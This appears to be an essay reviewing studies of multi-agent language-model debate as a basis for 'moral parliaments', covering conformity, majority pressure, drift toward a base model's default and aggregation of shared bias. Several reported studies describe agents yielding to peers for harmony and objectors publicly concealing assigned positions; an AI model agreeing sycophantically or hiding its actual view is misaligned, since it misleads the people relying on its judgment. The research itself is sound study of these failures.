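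Batra and colleagues first tested when agents change their minds. For each answer that changed between rounds, they returned to the point where the agent had read its prompt but written nothing, and forced it to answer immediately. For Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the changes in debate were already in place at that point, compared with 22.3% of the changes in reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. Qwen's debate figure was between 75% and 78% on moral trade-offs and questions about ethical frameworks.

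This makes it harder to judge a moral parliament by its transcript. A delegate may write three careful paragraphs arguing that its theory, properly understood, supports the majority's proposal, even though it had settled on the proposal before writing any of them.

This result needs careful interpretation, however, because the answer that an agent in a debate is about to adopt is usually already in another agent's message, so a forced answer can easily match it. An agent that reflects alone has no such prompt. Batra and colleagues also inserted reasoning about a different question before the forced answer, and the gap between debate and reflection shrank from 43 points to under 5. Most of the gap closed because solitary changes became easier to predict: the reflection figure rose from 22.3% to 48.0%, while the debate figure fell only from 65.4% to 52.6%. Batra and colleagues conclude that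 unrelated reasoning removes the effect, but they don't explain the rise in the reflection figure.

An agent that changes its answer early may also be responding to the arguments it has just read. To test what caused the changes, Batra and colleagues showed agents either the others' answers alone or their reasoning without the final line. On the moral questions, the answers alone multiplied Qwen's odds of switching by about 1.8, the reasoning by about 4, and the full messages by about 7 (converted here from the paper's logarithmic scale). The first two effects multiply to almost exactly the third, as they would if the agent treated an answer and the argument for it as separate pieces of evidence. The combined effect of answers and reasoning was smaller than that of the full messages for Llama and larger for Gemma.

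Reasoning accounted for about 70% of the total influence on moral questions for all three models, and bare answers accounted for the rest. However, removing the last line may not hide the answer, since an argument usually makes clear which answer it supports.

### More agreement, including on errors

After three rounds, the majority was more accurate than the copies' first vote by 1.2 percentage points on Qwen and Gemma. On Llama the gain was half a point, which chance could explain. Discussion had a much clearer effect on how often all three copies gave the same wrong answer. Compared with reflection, this happened more often by 3.1 points on Qwen, 3.6 on Gemma and 7.4 on Llama. For two of the models, Batra and colleagues report the share of such questions by subject:

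| All three copies wrong in the same way | Qwen, reflection | Qwen, debate | Llama, reflection | Llama, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning | 6.7% | 9.5% | 11.0% | 22.9% |
| Values and moral judgment | 6.1% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Safety and refusal | 6.9% | 10.1% | 16.0% | 19.8% |

On moral questions, the rate rose by more than half on Qwen and more than doubled on Llama. "Wrong" here applies only to moral questions with an official answer. Most of those answers come from an existing collection of annotated moral judgments. The rest come from Claude Opus 5, which wrote the questions, and the paper documents no human check of them.

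Agreement grew much more on questions with no official answer. Discussion increased unanimous agreement among the three copies of Qwen by 37 percentage points on moral trade-offs and by 34 on public policy, the largest increases in the benchmark. Batra and colleagues had chosen these questions because both sides are defensible. A parliament would have to deal with many questions of this kind.

On plainly harmful requests the increase was close to zero, because the copies already agreed before the discussion. If the base model avoids an option in every role, as in the example of a panel on assisted dying, the delegates have no disagreement to discuss, and a longer debate won't lead them to consider that option.

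Discussion also removed most of the copies' remaining independence. Batra and colleagues used the survey-statistics formula described earlier to calculate the effective number of votes from whether each copy was right or wrong. On questions where the copies had disagreed at the start, three debating copies were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three reflecting copies.

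That figure shows that the last round of votes is not a set of separate opinions, so a parliament that reports "unanimous after discussion" should also report the positions its delegates held beforehand. The figure alone doesn't show that discussion did any harm. If the copies always end up unanimous, their effective number of votes is close to one whether they are right on 60% of questions or on 99%. The same is true of a human jury that deliberates until it agrees.

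Delegates make many of their changes of answer early in a discussion. No copy changed its answer after the first exchange in 90% of the twelve-round debates between copies of Qwen, 88% of those between copies of Gemma, and 70% of those between copies of Llama. Yet the copies of Qwen and Llama wrote longer messages in later rounds. A long transcript can therefore make a chamber look as if it deliberated thoroughly when its members stopped changing their answers near the beginning.

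When the copies began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. The largest bloc in a parliament already has the most seats, so if its size also helps it win over smaller blocs, credence counts twice, once in the allocation of seats and again in the discussion. Kira's ten Animal Welfare delegates are supposed to have ten votes to bargain with, but they would have none if they adopted the majority's view of their own theory before the bargaining started.

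### The errors that discussion repairs

Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, recorded whether three copies of a model had a right or wrong majority before and after discussing exam questions. A panel of GLM-4.6 lost six right majorities during discussion and repaired five wrong ones. The number of right majorities fell only from 152 to 151 out of 200 questions, so accuracy alone hides most of these changes.

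In 6,525 debates between copies of open models, the panels corrected 804 initially wrong majorities and abandoned 251 initially right ones. Keeping the first majority in every debate would have prevented all 251 losses but lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. Proposals to protect delegates by forbidding discussion therefore need to account for the corrections that would also be lost.

That comparison is with the first vote, however, so the copies might have made some of the 804 repairs alone. Li and colleagues tested this in a follow-up by giving each copy the debate prompt with only its own previous answer. When ties counted as errors, reconsidering alone was less accurate than debate in all 12 settings, by 1.4 to 4.8 points. When ties received the credit that a random choice would earn, reconsidering alone ranged from 1.6 points worse than debate to 0.4 points better. Much of debate's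 advantage therefore came from producing a majority where there would otherwise have been a tie. Breaking ties this way helps on an exam, which needs a single answer, but not in a parliament, where delegates with conflicting theories should be split before they bargain.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, reported a more negative result with ten copies of older models on difficult arithmetic and on university-level science, logic and accounting. The table shows it beside Hao and colleagues' result for GPT-4o.

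| Panel | Questions | One agent, first answer | Panel after debate | Panel after reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × GPT-4o | General exam | 75.1% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| 10 × Qwen2.5-7B | Arithmetic | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| 10 × Qwen2.5-7B | Science and logic | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| 10 × Ministral-3-8B | Arithmetic | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| 10 × Ministral-3-8B | Science and logic | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
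| 10 × Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| 10 × Llama-3.1-8B | Science and logic | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

Debate did not beat reconsidering alone in any of the seven rows, though the differences for Llama are small enough that they could be due to chance. In arithmetic debates, Ministral abandoned 70% of its right answers and corrected only 11% of its wrong ones. Qwen abandoned 7% of its right answers and corrected 19% of its wrong ones, but its panel did worse than one whose members worked alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to the majority vote, which they say settled on wrong answers and cancelled out the individual gains.

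In a third condition, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, to check whether a longer prompt is enough to lower a model's accuracy. For Qwen on arithmetic, accuracy was 63.2% with the unrelated reasoning, higher than with the relevant reasoning. The test was somewhat unfair to debate, though. Delegates in a moral parliament would presumably be able to give their full arguments, whereas these agents saw only a shortened version of one another's reasoning, of about a hundred words, and an argument cut off halfway through a calculation may well confuse its reader.

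In the GPT-4o experiment, repairs and new errors mostly cancelled out. Hao and colleagues excluded agents that changed their answers when reconsidering alone, which left 3,277 stable answers. When the remaining agents saw the other copies' answers without any reasons, 960 of them (29.3%) adopted one. This repaired an error in 349 cases, created one in 295, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 316. A further 487 agents kept their own answers at that stage but adopted another copy's answer when they also saw the reasoning. Among these, 166 changes created an error and 146 repaired one.

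Agents showed some judgment about which answers to accept. When at least one copy had the right answer, agents that were wrong adopted it about 33% of the time, while agents that were right adopted a wrong one about 24% of the time. Hao and colleagues adjusted both figures for how many copies supported the agent's first answer. Agents that are wrong are probably also less certain, which would make them easier to persuade. In that case, discussion would help even if no agent evaluated the arguments well.

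Discussion can correct a wrong agent only if another agent starts with the right answer. On questions where the five copies disagreed, 1,811 stable agents started out wrong, and for 891 of them, none of the other four copies had the right answer either. On the other 3,852 questions, all five copies gave the same answer, so an agent that was wrong had no other answer to consider.

The same limit applies to Kira's delegates if they all start with the base model's mistake about clams. Discussion between copies is most effective at correcting mistakes that only one copy happens to make, and least effective at correcting those that come from their shared base model.

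Role instructions might help here, because they give delegates different things to look for. An Animal Welfare delegate has more reason than a Human Welfare one to ask what is known about clams, and what it finds could correct the other delegates. This is perhaps the best argument for letting moral delegates talk, but none of these studies tested it. Better models would also help. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, panels from weaker model families lost far more of their correct majorities. Panels of six Qwen models lost an average of 25%, while those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2% and those of a DeepSeek model lost none. However, these experiments used exam questions, and the skill that helps a model keep a right answer would not obviously protect a minority moral theory.

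### Agreeableness and the weight of numbers

Post-training offers one explanation for why copies give way. Models learn from human ratings, people tend to rate agreement highly, and a habit of agreeing may carry over to conversations with other models. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the task. It examines debates that began with a disagreement and at least one right answer. When copies of Llama-3.3-70B debated common-sense questions, 86% of such debates between two copies and 49% among three ended without every copy giving the right answer.

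The measure counts a debate as a failure if the agents still disagree at the end, so two completely stubborn agents would fail every time. The failure rates are therefore not rates of sycophancy. In a parliament, the measure would often penalize delegates for disagreeing when they should, because their theories conflict.

Yao and colleagues also varied the agents' agreeableness with eight instructions, ranging from a "troublemaker" who thinks independently to a "peacemaker" who seeks harmony even if accuracy suffers. In debates without a judge, groups of only peacemakers did worst, and groups that combined the two types did best. So an instruction can make a delegate harder to persuade. But telling every delegate to be stubborn wouldn't work, because delegates that never give way can't bargain. A more suitable instruction would let a delegate revise its account of its theory only for reasons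 that count under that theory, and would leave it free to trade votes.

Some evidence suggests that the number of agents giving an answer influences a delegate more than a general tendency to agree does. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o invented answers from four other agents and varied how many were right. When one was right and the other three gave the same wrong answer, 14% of GPT-4o's final answers were right. The figure rose to 61% with two right answers and 89% with three. Most of the increase came when the wrong answer lost its majority. A general tendency to agree would not by itself explain the increase, because GPT-4o had other agents to agree with in every condition.

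A few peers can be enough to sway an agent. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that on arithmetic, agents that read only two others adopted the majority's answer 69% of the time, and agents that read nine did so 73% of the time. The highest rate they found was 85.5%, on the exam questions. That figure must either include agents that already held the majority's answer or leave out most of the agents that did, because the rates at which agents gained and lost right answers imply that no more than about half of them can have changed their answers.

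A message's label also affects its influence. When Batra and colleagues relabelled another agent's message as the receiving agent's own earlier answer, without changing the wording, the odds that the receiving agent would follow it rose by a factor of two to four. The copies therefore give extra weight to messages they take to be their own, rather than simply deferring to others.

In a related test, the researchers introduced the other agent as either a professor or a member of the public, with a good or bad record on similar questions. Compared with a bad record, a good one multiplied the odds of adopting the agent's answer by about 1.8 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. The title of professor had little effect on Qwen and Llama but roughly doubled the odds for Gemma.

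Each theory's influence in a parliament is supposed to come from its credence. But if the designer introduces one delegate as a seasoned ethicist whose past advice has proved sound, and another only as a Kantian, the first may win arguments because of its description. The simplest precaution is to introduce all the delegates in the same way.

### Changed views or changed answers

A delegate that yields may now share the majority's view of its theory, or it may only be repeating what the others said. If it still holds its earlier view, a designer might be able to recover that view, for instance with a secret ballot.

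In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for such a view inside the network. They asked a model questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. The model has to identify Spain to answer Madrid, but nobody mentions Spain. After the model had answered correctly, three scripted agents gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Ni and Zou then used a method that translates the network's internal activity into the words it is disposed to produce, and checked whether Spain was still among them when the model said Rome.

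The researchers ran the test twice, once with the model's first answer visible and once with it hidden. In the table, a trace of 1 would mean the original country or city was always among the hundred most strongly represented words and an unrelated one never was.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Trace after giving in, visible | Trace after giving in, hidden |
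|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The models that gave in often still represented the intermediate step, such as Spain, that had led to their original answer. This doesn't show that they still believed it, because a model may work out that step each time it reads the question, whatever answer it is about to give. In the two Qwen models, strengthening the internal representation of the original country or city brought back the first answer in 41% and 19% of cases, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated one. It had no effect in Gemma and Llama.

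Batra and colleagues found the opposite pattern on moral questions. When Qwen debated trade-offs and policy questions, the answer they read from its internal probabilities changed 15 to 20 points more often than its written answer. If the copies had kept their own view and only voiced the majority's, the written answers should have changed more often. Batra and colleagues give little detail about how they made this comparison, and the result comes from one model, so it is only a reason to doubt that debate affects factual and moral answers in the same way.

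Ni and Zou's most useful figures for a designer are in the first row. Qwen3.5-4B gave in eleven times as often when it couldn't see its own earlier statements. Two of the other models also gave in more often, but Llama gave in less, and Ni and Zou describe this comparison as exploratory. Keeping each delegate's opening statement in its prompt takes very little extra computation and preserves a record of what the delegate took its theory to require. A system that shortens long discussions to save space could delete that statement.

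*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) is the study closest to delegates with assigned positions. It placed 20 agents in discussions of norms such as working in the office five days a week. Instructions gave sixteen of them a private objection to the norm, and the other four supported it. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of the objectors did not oppose the norm in public. If moral delegates behaved like this, a theory with most of the seats could go unrepresented in the discussion.

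The instructions account for part of the result. They included statements that most people seemed to support the norm and that the objectors wanted to fit in. Without these two instructions, the range was 52% to 92%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 92% to 52%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 79% to 89%.

The scoring also favors the hypothesis. A program looked for words of support or opposition and counted neutral statements as conforming, so an agent that asked a question or described both sides would have counted as conforming. People who checked GPT-4o-mini's discussions found more conformity than the program did (70% compared with 58%), but they too had only two categories to choose from. YS asked the agents for their honest opinion only before the discussion, so we can't tell whether the quiet objectors still objected at the end.

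Moral delegates are instead told to speak for their theory in public. That should make them more outspoken than agents given a private doubt and a wish to fit in, so these rates are probably too high for a parliament. But the study does show that an agent won't necessarily defend a position written into its instructions. A single open objection also seldom raised opposition by much. When one participant objected and asked whether anyone else felt the same, opposition rose by more than 30 points in at most 26% of scenarios for seven of the eight models, and in 48% for GPT-4o.

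After the discussions, YS asked the objectors in three of the models what percentage of the group privately opposed the norm. The correct answer was 80%, but the average guess was 66% for GPT-4o-mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi-K2.7. Delegates who misjudge the chamber like this would bargain badly even if they stayed loyal to their theories. A delegate that thinks it is in the minority may offer a concession on the next motion in exchange for votes, even though most of the chamber already agrees with it.

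## Which way discussion moves moral and political verdicts

Batra and colleagues found that copies of one model become more unanimous when they discuss moral trade-offs, but greater unanimity could favour either side. For a parliament, the direction of movement matters at least as much as the amount. If delegates change their minds at random, each theory's gains and losses will roughly cancel out over many decisions, but if discussion keeps favouring one theory, that theory will have more influence than its credence justifies.

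### Groups that accept more harm

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared how single models and groups of two or three copies judged well-known moral dilemmas. The models were GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. A single agent read a dilemma, explained its view and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In groups, the copies discussed the dilemma for six rounds, rating the act at the end of each message, and then each gave a final rating in private.

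Some of the dilemmas were personal, such as pushing one person to his death to save five. Others were impersonal, such as flipping a switch with the same result. In the personal dilemmas, groups accepted the harm more readily than single agents did. Their odds of giving a rating above any given point were about 1.8 times as high (a difference of 0.594 on the log-odds scale). If single agents gave a rating of 5 or more in 20% of runs, for example, groups would do so in about 31%. Groups and single agents did not differ significantly in the impersonal dilemmas, and pairs and triads did not differ reliably.

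All six models became more utilitarian in groups. Gemma 3 shifted the most, at 1.65, and GPT-4.1 the least, at 0.57, though its shift was significant only in triads. Results were less uniform on a second set of dilemmas, which compared harm through action with harm through inaction. Groups of Qwen3 and QwQ again became more utilitarian about actions, but groups of Qwen2.5 became less so, and groups of GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 became less utilitarian about inaction. The evidence that groups are more utilitarian is therefore strongest for direct, personal harm.

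One published discussion shows how far ratings can move. In its wartime dilemma, an enemy doctor will kill one of a parent's two children in an experiment, and will kill both if the parent refuses to choose. The first agent rates choosing a child at 2, the next three messages give 3, 4 and 5, and both agents end the discussion at 6. One of them then gives 7 in private, so it had not raised its rating only to agree in public.

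The early messages add relevant considerations, such as the coercion the parent faces. The later ones mostly repeat them, and the rating rises from 5 to 6 after a remark that the scores may "underestimate the complexity of the situation". Complexity is not a reason to find an act more acceptable. The final rating may still be defensible, because both children would die if the parent refused to choose.

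The experiment's design limits what we can infer from it about a parliament. The agents had no moral theories to represent, and their prompt set group consensus as the goal. The experiment also didn't control for reflection, since an agent working alone rated each dilemma once, while each agent in a group rated it several times.

Third, the models' average solo ratings for personal dilemmas ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, all below the scale's midpoint of 4, so a group that only moved toward the midpoint would look more utilitarian. Ratings in the discussion about the two children went well past the midpoint, so moderation can't explain every case, but it could explain part of the average shift.

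If the same shift occurred among delegates with assigned theories, deontology would lose votes. The shift might also offset an omission bias in the base model and bring some utilitarian delegates back to their theory, but it would move the whole chamber, including the Kantians.

### Outcomes, norms and willingness to act

A group may accept more harm because it cares more about outcomes, cares less about the rule against harming, or is more willing to act in general. To tell these explanations apart, Keshmirian and colleagues used a questionnaire in which the choice with the best outcome sometimes follows the moral norm and sometimes breaks it. The table shows how approval of acting should change under each explanation if nothing else changes.

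| Best outcome comes from | Norm favours | Outcomes matter more | Norms matter less | Readier to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | Acting | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Acting | Not acting | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Not acting | Not acting | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Not acting | Acting | Falls | Falls | Rises |

According to Rokosz and others (2025), cited by Keshmirian and colleagues, the utilitarian shift in human groups comes entirely from greater sensitivity to outcomes. When all the models were pooled, only the first kind of case changed significantly, and only barely (p = 0.045). Keshmirian and colleagues interpret this change as greater sensitivity to outcomes, as in people.

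I put little weight on that interpretation, because a greater readiness to act would also raise approval in the first row, and greater sensitivity to outcomes should have changed the other three rows too. The second row most resembles the personal dilemmas, where acting saves more people but breaks a rule. The pooled results showed no significant change in that row, so the questionnaire did not reproduce the shift it was supposed to explain.

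The results varied by model. Groups of GPT-4.1 changed only in the second kind of case, where Keshmirian and colleagues describe them as more willing to make exceptions to moral rules when the gain is large. Groups of Llama 3.3 became more utilitarian in two kinds of case, but they also became more favourable to some decisions with the worst outcomes, and closer attention to outcomes can't explain that change. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that model groups, unlike human groups, reach similar verdicts in different ways, some through weaker attachment to norms and some through greater impartiality.

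The evidence for impartiality is hard to interpret. A second questionnaire measured impartiality, meaning equal concern for strangers, separately from willingness to harm someone as a means to an end. According to the text, groups became more impartial overall, but in the results table the change in impartiality is negative for five of the six models and the change in willingness to harm is positive for five. If positive numbers mean more agreement in groups, as they do in the main results, most models became less impartial and more willing to harm.

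The explanation matters because the delegates' theories differ. A stronger focus on outcomes would make a utilitarian delegate more faithful to its theory but could make a Kantian delegate less faithful to its own. A general readiness to act could lead both to verdicts that their theories don't support.

### Partisans who return to the default

Delegates with assigned positions might resist such shifts better than agents with none. In the closest early test, *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) had one model play a Republican, a Democrat and a "default" agent whose only instruction was "You are an American". The agents debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Between rounds, each agent rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10, and these ratings were kept out of the conversation. The main results are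 GPT-3.5 averages over 40 debates per topic with different personas.

The default agent kept its position while both partisans moved towards it. On three topics, the default was closer to the Democrat's view, so the Republican moved much more. On illegal immigration, where the default favoured neither side, the partisans met near the middle. Most of the movement happened in the first round. Two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B, gave similar results, though with Mistral only the partisan further from the default moved.

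Taubenfeld and colleagues removed the default agent to test whether it had moved the partisans by arguing well. The partisans still moved towards the position it had held, even when both debaters were Republicans or both were Democrats. People, by contrast, tend to become more extreme when they talk with others who share their views. Two Republican agents that both start out thinking climate change is a minor problem have no opponent, so it is hard to attribute their movement towards the default to an opponent's arguments.

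Forgetting is another possible explanation. Each agent received its background story again before every reply, but the story made up a smaller share of the prompt as the conversation grew. If this weakens the role instruction, an agent could return to the default without being persuaded by the debate. The theory would lose its votes either way, but the remedy would be different. Shorter transcripts or a reminder of the theory before each vote might help against forgetting, but would do less if the delegate applies its own preference even when it remembers its role clearly.

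Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the model's default views by training Mistral on 2,000 answers from a Republican agent, which had answered 100 political questions 20 times each. When the original personas debated again on the retrained model, all three agents, including the Democrat, took positions closer to the Republican view. The default agent's final rating of racism as a problem fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 1.9 with the basic training method, and to 0.4 with a more aggressive one.

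This is the best causal evidence that the base model's leaning affects the agents built on it, because the instructions stayed the same and only the weights changed. It is weaker evidence about the effect of discussion, because if retraining moved the Democrat's opening position, the later positions would move too, even if the debate worked as before. Isolating that effect would require agents on both versions of the model to start from the same ratings.

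### Echo chambers and shared models

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, repeated these debates with more specific questions and newer models, including Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o-mini. They replaced the topic of racism with abortion, ran each ten-round debate ten times, and had a separate model score every statement from 1 to 7. This scoring doesn't rely on the agents' own ratings, but it covers only what the agents said in public.

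Republican agents reportedly moved towards the neutral and Democrat agents, who mostly stayed where they were. The charts show exceptions. In the baseline debate on gun control, the Republican first moved towards agreement and then returned to stronger opposition. Because the drift reversed on one of the four topics, it is a tendency that a designer can't assume will hold for a new moral question.

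Two partisans from the same party again did not become more extreme on their own. When a neutral agent joined them, Republican pairs became more extreme on illegal immigration, and Democratic pairs on guns and abortion. Without the neutral agent, one of the two Republicans typically dropped its persona and argued the other side. This suggests that in some same-party debates, an agent changes position because a debate needs an opponent. Taubenfeld and colleagues found no significant difference when they replaced the word "debate" with terms such as "conversation", but their agents also lacked an explicit audience. Bandaru and colleagues told their partisans to influence the neutral agent, which gave them a reason to stay in role.

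Moral delegates might likewise hold their positions better if they could win votes from undecided members. But in a parliament where every delegate represents a theory, nobody is undecided, and several delegates for one theory might start to disagree just to keep the discussion going.

Bandaru and colleagues also tested whether agents side with others that run on the same model. On gun control, the neutral agent took a similar position whether it shared a model with the Democrat or the Republican. The personas did not specify which model any agent ran on, so this result is consistent with Batra and colleagues' finding that a copy gives extra weight to a message labelled as its own. An agent may respond to such a label without recognising its own model's writing.

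This result is reassuring because a chamber built from two base models would probably not split into voting blocs by model. It doesn't rule out a default that both models share.

When the agents knew they were giving closing statements, the Republican agents moved further from their opening positions, by more than twice the distance they had moved on average during the debate. Without the announcement, they hardly moved in the last round. The figure is an average of ratios, which can become large when the earlier movement was small, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. The effect is still a reason to collect a delegate's account of its theory before announcing the vote.

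### Three different models on everyday disputes

Most debates in the experiments so far were between agents with the same base model. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) paired models from different companies. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged who was at fault in 1,000 disputes from Reddit, chosen because human commenters disagreed about them. The researchers gave the models no roles and prompted them to look for the correct verdict and not to change their minds merely to agree. In one format, both models answered at the same time and saw each other's answers only in the next round, for up to four rounds.

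| Pair | First model changed its verdict | Second model changed its verdict | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Claude, Gemini | 34.1% | 33.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1, Gemini | 0.6% | 41.2% | 17.4% |

The percentages cover all 1,000 disputes, including those on which the two models agreed at once. GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first on 464. Gemini changed its verdict in 412 of these and GPT-4.1 in six. Only 290 of the 464 debates ended in agreement, so Gemini must have changed its verdict in at least 122 debates that ended in disagreement. Gemini therefore did not always adopt GPT-4.1's answer when it changed its verdict.

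GPT-4.1 cleared the person telling the story in 79% to 85% of its first verdicts, compared with just over half for the other two models. It rarely changed its verdict in this format, so discussion tended to move its partner toward clearing the storyteller too. The outcome in a mixed panel can therefore depend on which model changes its verdicts least. Delegates built from one base model don't differ in this way unless their roles make them, so any one of them is unlikely to hold out against their shared default.

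GPT-4.1 stuck to its verdicts only when both models answered at once. When the models spoke in turn, each verdict already given in a round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing the same one by 9.2, compared with 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 (almost no effect) for Claude. Nearly 90% of debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 ended in the first round when Claude spoke first, but only about 40% did when GPT-4.1 spoke first. The quality of the arguments should not depend this much on speaking order. A parliament can avoid much of this effect by collecting all the opening statements before showing any of them.

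The prompt also affected the verdicts before any discussion began. Gemini cleared the storyteller in about 51% of disputes when its instructions described a debate, but in about 27% when it judged alone under different instructions. The difference was much smaller for GPT-4.1 and Claude. To tell whether delegates have moved to the base model's default, researchers therefore need to measure that default under the debate instructions, leaving out only the assigned theory.

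Instructions about agreement also affect verdicts. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to weigh consensus equally with correctness, all three changed their verdicts more often, and the share of unresolved debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini fell from 17.4% to 7.3%. Keshmirian and colleagues gave their agents consensus as the only stated goal, so that instruction may explain part of the shift they found.

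Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model label up to five values, such as personal autonomy or empathy, in each explanation to see whether the reasons changed along with the verdicts. When two models agreed on a verdict, they typically shared about three of the five values. The overlap in values grew by 30% to 60% in debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, but by only 6% to 17% in debates that stayed unresolved.

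This pattern would appear whether a model was persuaded by an argument about autonomy and so began to cite autonomy, or changed its verdict first and then adopted the reasons its partner had given for it.

### Drift or persuasion

A base model's default may be right. It reflects a great deal of human moral argument, and a delegate might move towards it because the arguments on that side are better. In the experiments, partisans moved towards the verdict that the model gives alone, whereas uninstructed copies that discussed personal dilemmas moved away from it. A group of copies can evidently have its own default, which nobody could predict by asking one copy once.

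One way to distinguish drift from persuasion is to vary whether the arguments are sound and which side they support. A delegate that responds to reasons should move further after a sound argument than after a flawed one, whether or not the argument favours the default verdict. A drifting delegate should move towards the default after either kind of argument, and should resist a sound argument that leads away from it.

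*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) comes closest to measuring the role of argument quality. Wang and Koch recorded each model's position on 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then showed it an argument for a different position. The models closed 30% to 50% of the gap when the position argued for was one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% when it was four or more points away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the arguments for persuasiveness and clarity, and adjusting for these ratings and other features of the text changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3% to 19%.

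The models were therefore responding to something besides the apparent quality of the argument. This is partly reasonable, because a claim far from one's own view needs stronger support. But it also suggests that discussion could move delegates far from their starting views in small steps. An agent that rejects a jump from 2 to 6 might accept a 3, then a 4 and then a 5, as the agents did in the discussion about the two children. Nobody has directly compared a single large jump with a series of small ones.

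In another experiment, Wang and Koch placed a model among three copies with assigned positions. The more capable models held their position when two copies opposed them and one agreed, but yielded when all three opposed them. Good arguments could explain this difference only if the third opponent offered a better one than the lone supporter had.

Discussion can also lose the facts that good reasons depend on. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave copies of one model opposing positions and different subsets of the facts in 710 Reddit disputes. They measured the share of facts that could affect the verdict and still appeared in at least one agent's message. After three rounds in which every agent read all the others' messages, that share was 47% for GPT-4.1, 77% for Gemini 3 and 78% for Qwen 3.5.

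An agent may omit a fact because everyone already knows it, not because it has forgotten it. But Wan and colleagues also report that final positions remained anchored to the base model's own leanings. This matters for moral delegates because the agents were assigned positions on moral cases, though each position was only a yes or no on whether the case's author was wrong, with no supporting theory.

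The evidence for drift is strongest in the political debates, where same-party agents became more moderate with no opponent present, and changing the weights shifted agents' positions even when their instructions stayed the same. The arguments in those transcripts are much too weak for persuasion to explain both results. But the political experiments lacked a reflection control and used models that are now old. The shift in personal dilemmas could come from persuasion, repeated reconsideration or the instruction to agree, and we can't tell from the data how much each contributed.

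A direct test with moral delegates would be fairly easy to run. An experimenter could write a debate in advance and show a Kantian delegate two versions of it, one with a sound Kantian argument for changing the delegate's verdict and one with an argument that Kant's theory gives no reason to accept. The default would favour the proposed change in half the cases and oppose it in the other half. The delegate would also reconsider each case without reading any debate. If it changed its verdict mainly when the default favoured the change, even after the bad arguments, Kantianism would be losing votes through discussion without its delegate being given a reason to change sides.

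## How scoring, voting and bargaining carry a shared bias into the decision

A delegate may keep some of the base model's leaning through its role instructions and the discussion. The parliament may then add up scores, count ballots, or let the delegates strike deals before deciding. Averaging works well against mistakes that delegates make separately, but it doesn't dilute a leaning they share, though a designer might expect it to.

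### A shared bias in a weighted total

The Automated Parliament of 2023 chooses the answer with the highest credence-weighted total. Suppose that theory i has credence wᵢ and, correctly applied, gives option A the score tᵢ(A). Its delegate's actual score is

sᵢ(A) = tᵢ(A) + b(A) + eᵢ(A),

where b(A) is a bias that all the delegates share and eᵢ(A) is the delegate's own error. Because the credences sum to 1, the total is

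S(A) = Σ wᵢtᵢ(A) + b(A) + Σ wᵢeᵢ(A).

The delegates' individual errors shrink when combined, because each is weighted by its delegate's credence and some cancel out. If the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, their weighted sum has a standard deviation of σ√(Σwᵢ²), where wᵢ is delegate i's credence. With credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and σ = 0.1, that is about 0.058, while a shared bias of 0.1 stays at 0.1 because every delegate has it.

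Suppose a hospital must decide whether to move ventilators to the patients with the best prospects, and the base model is reluctant to endorse active intervention.

| | Utilitarian (0.4) | Virtue ethicist (0.3) | Kantian (0.3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move them, true scores | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Leave them, true scores | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| Move them, with a bias of −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.52 |

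The bias reverses the decision. If it lowered both options' scores by 0.1, the totals would be 0.52 and 0.48, and the better option would still win. Only a difference in bias between the options can change the result, and here a difference of more than 0.04 against the better option is enough.

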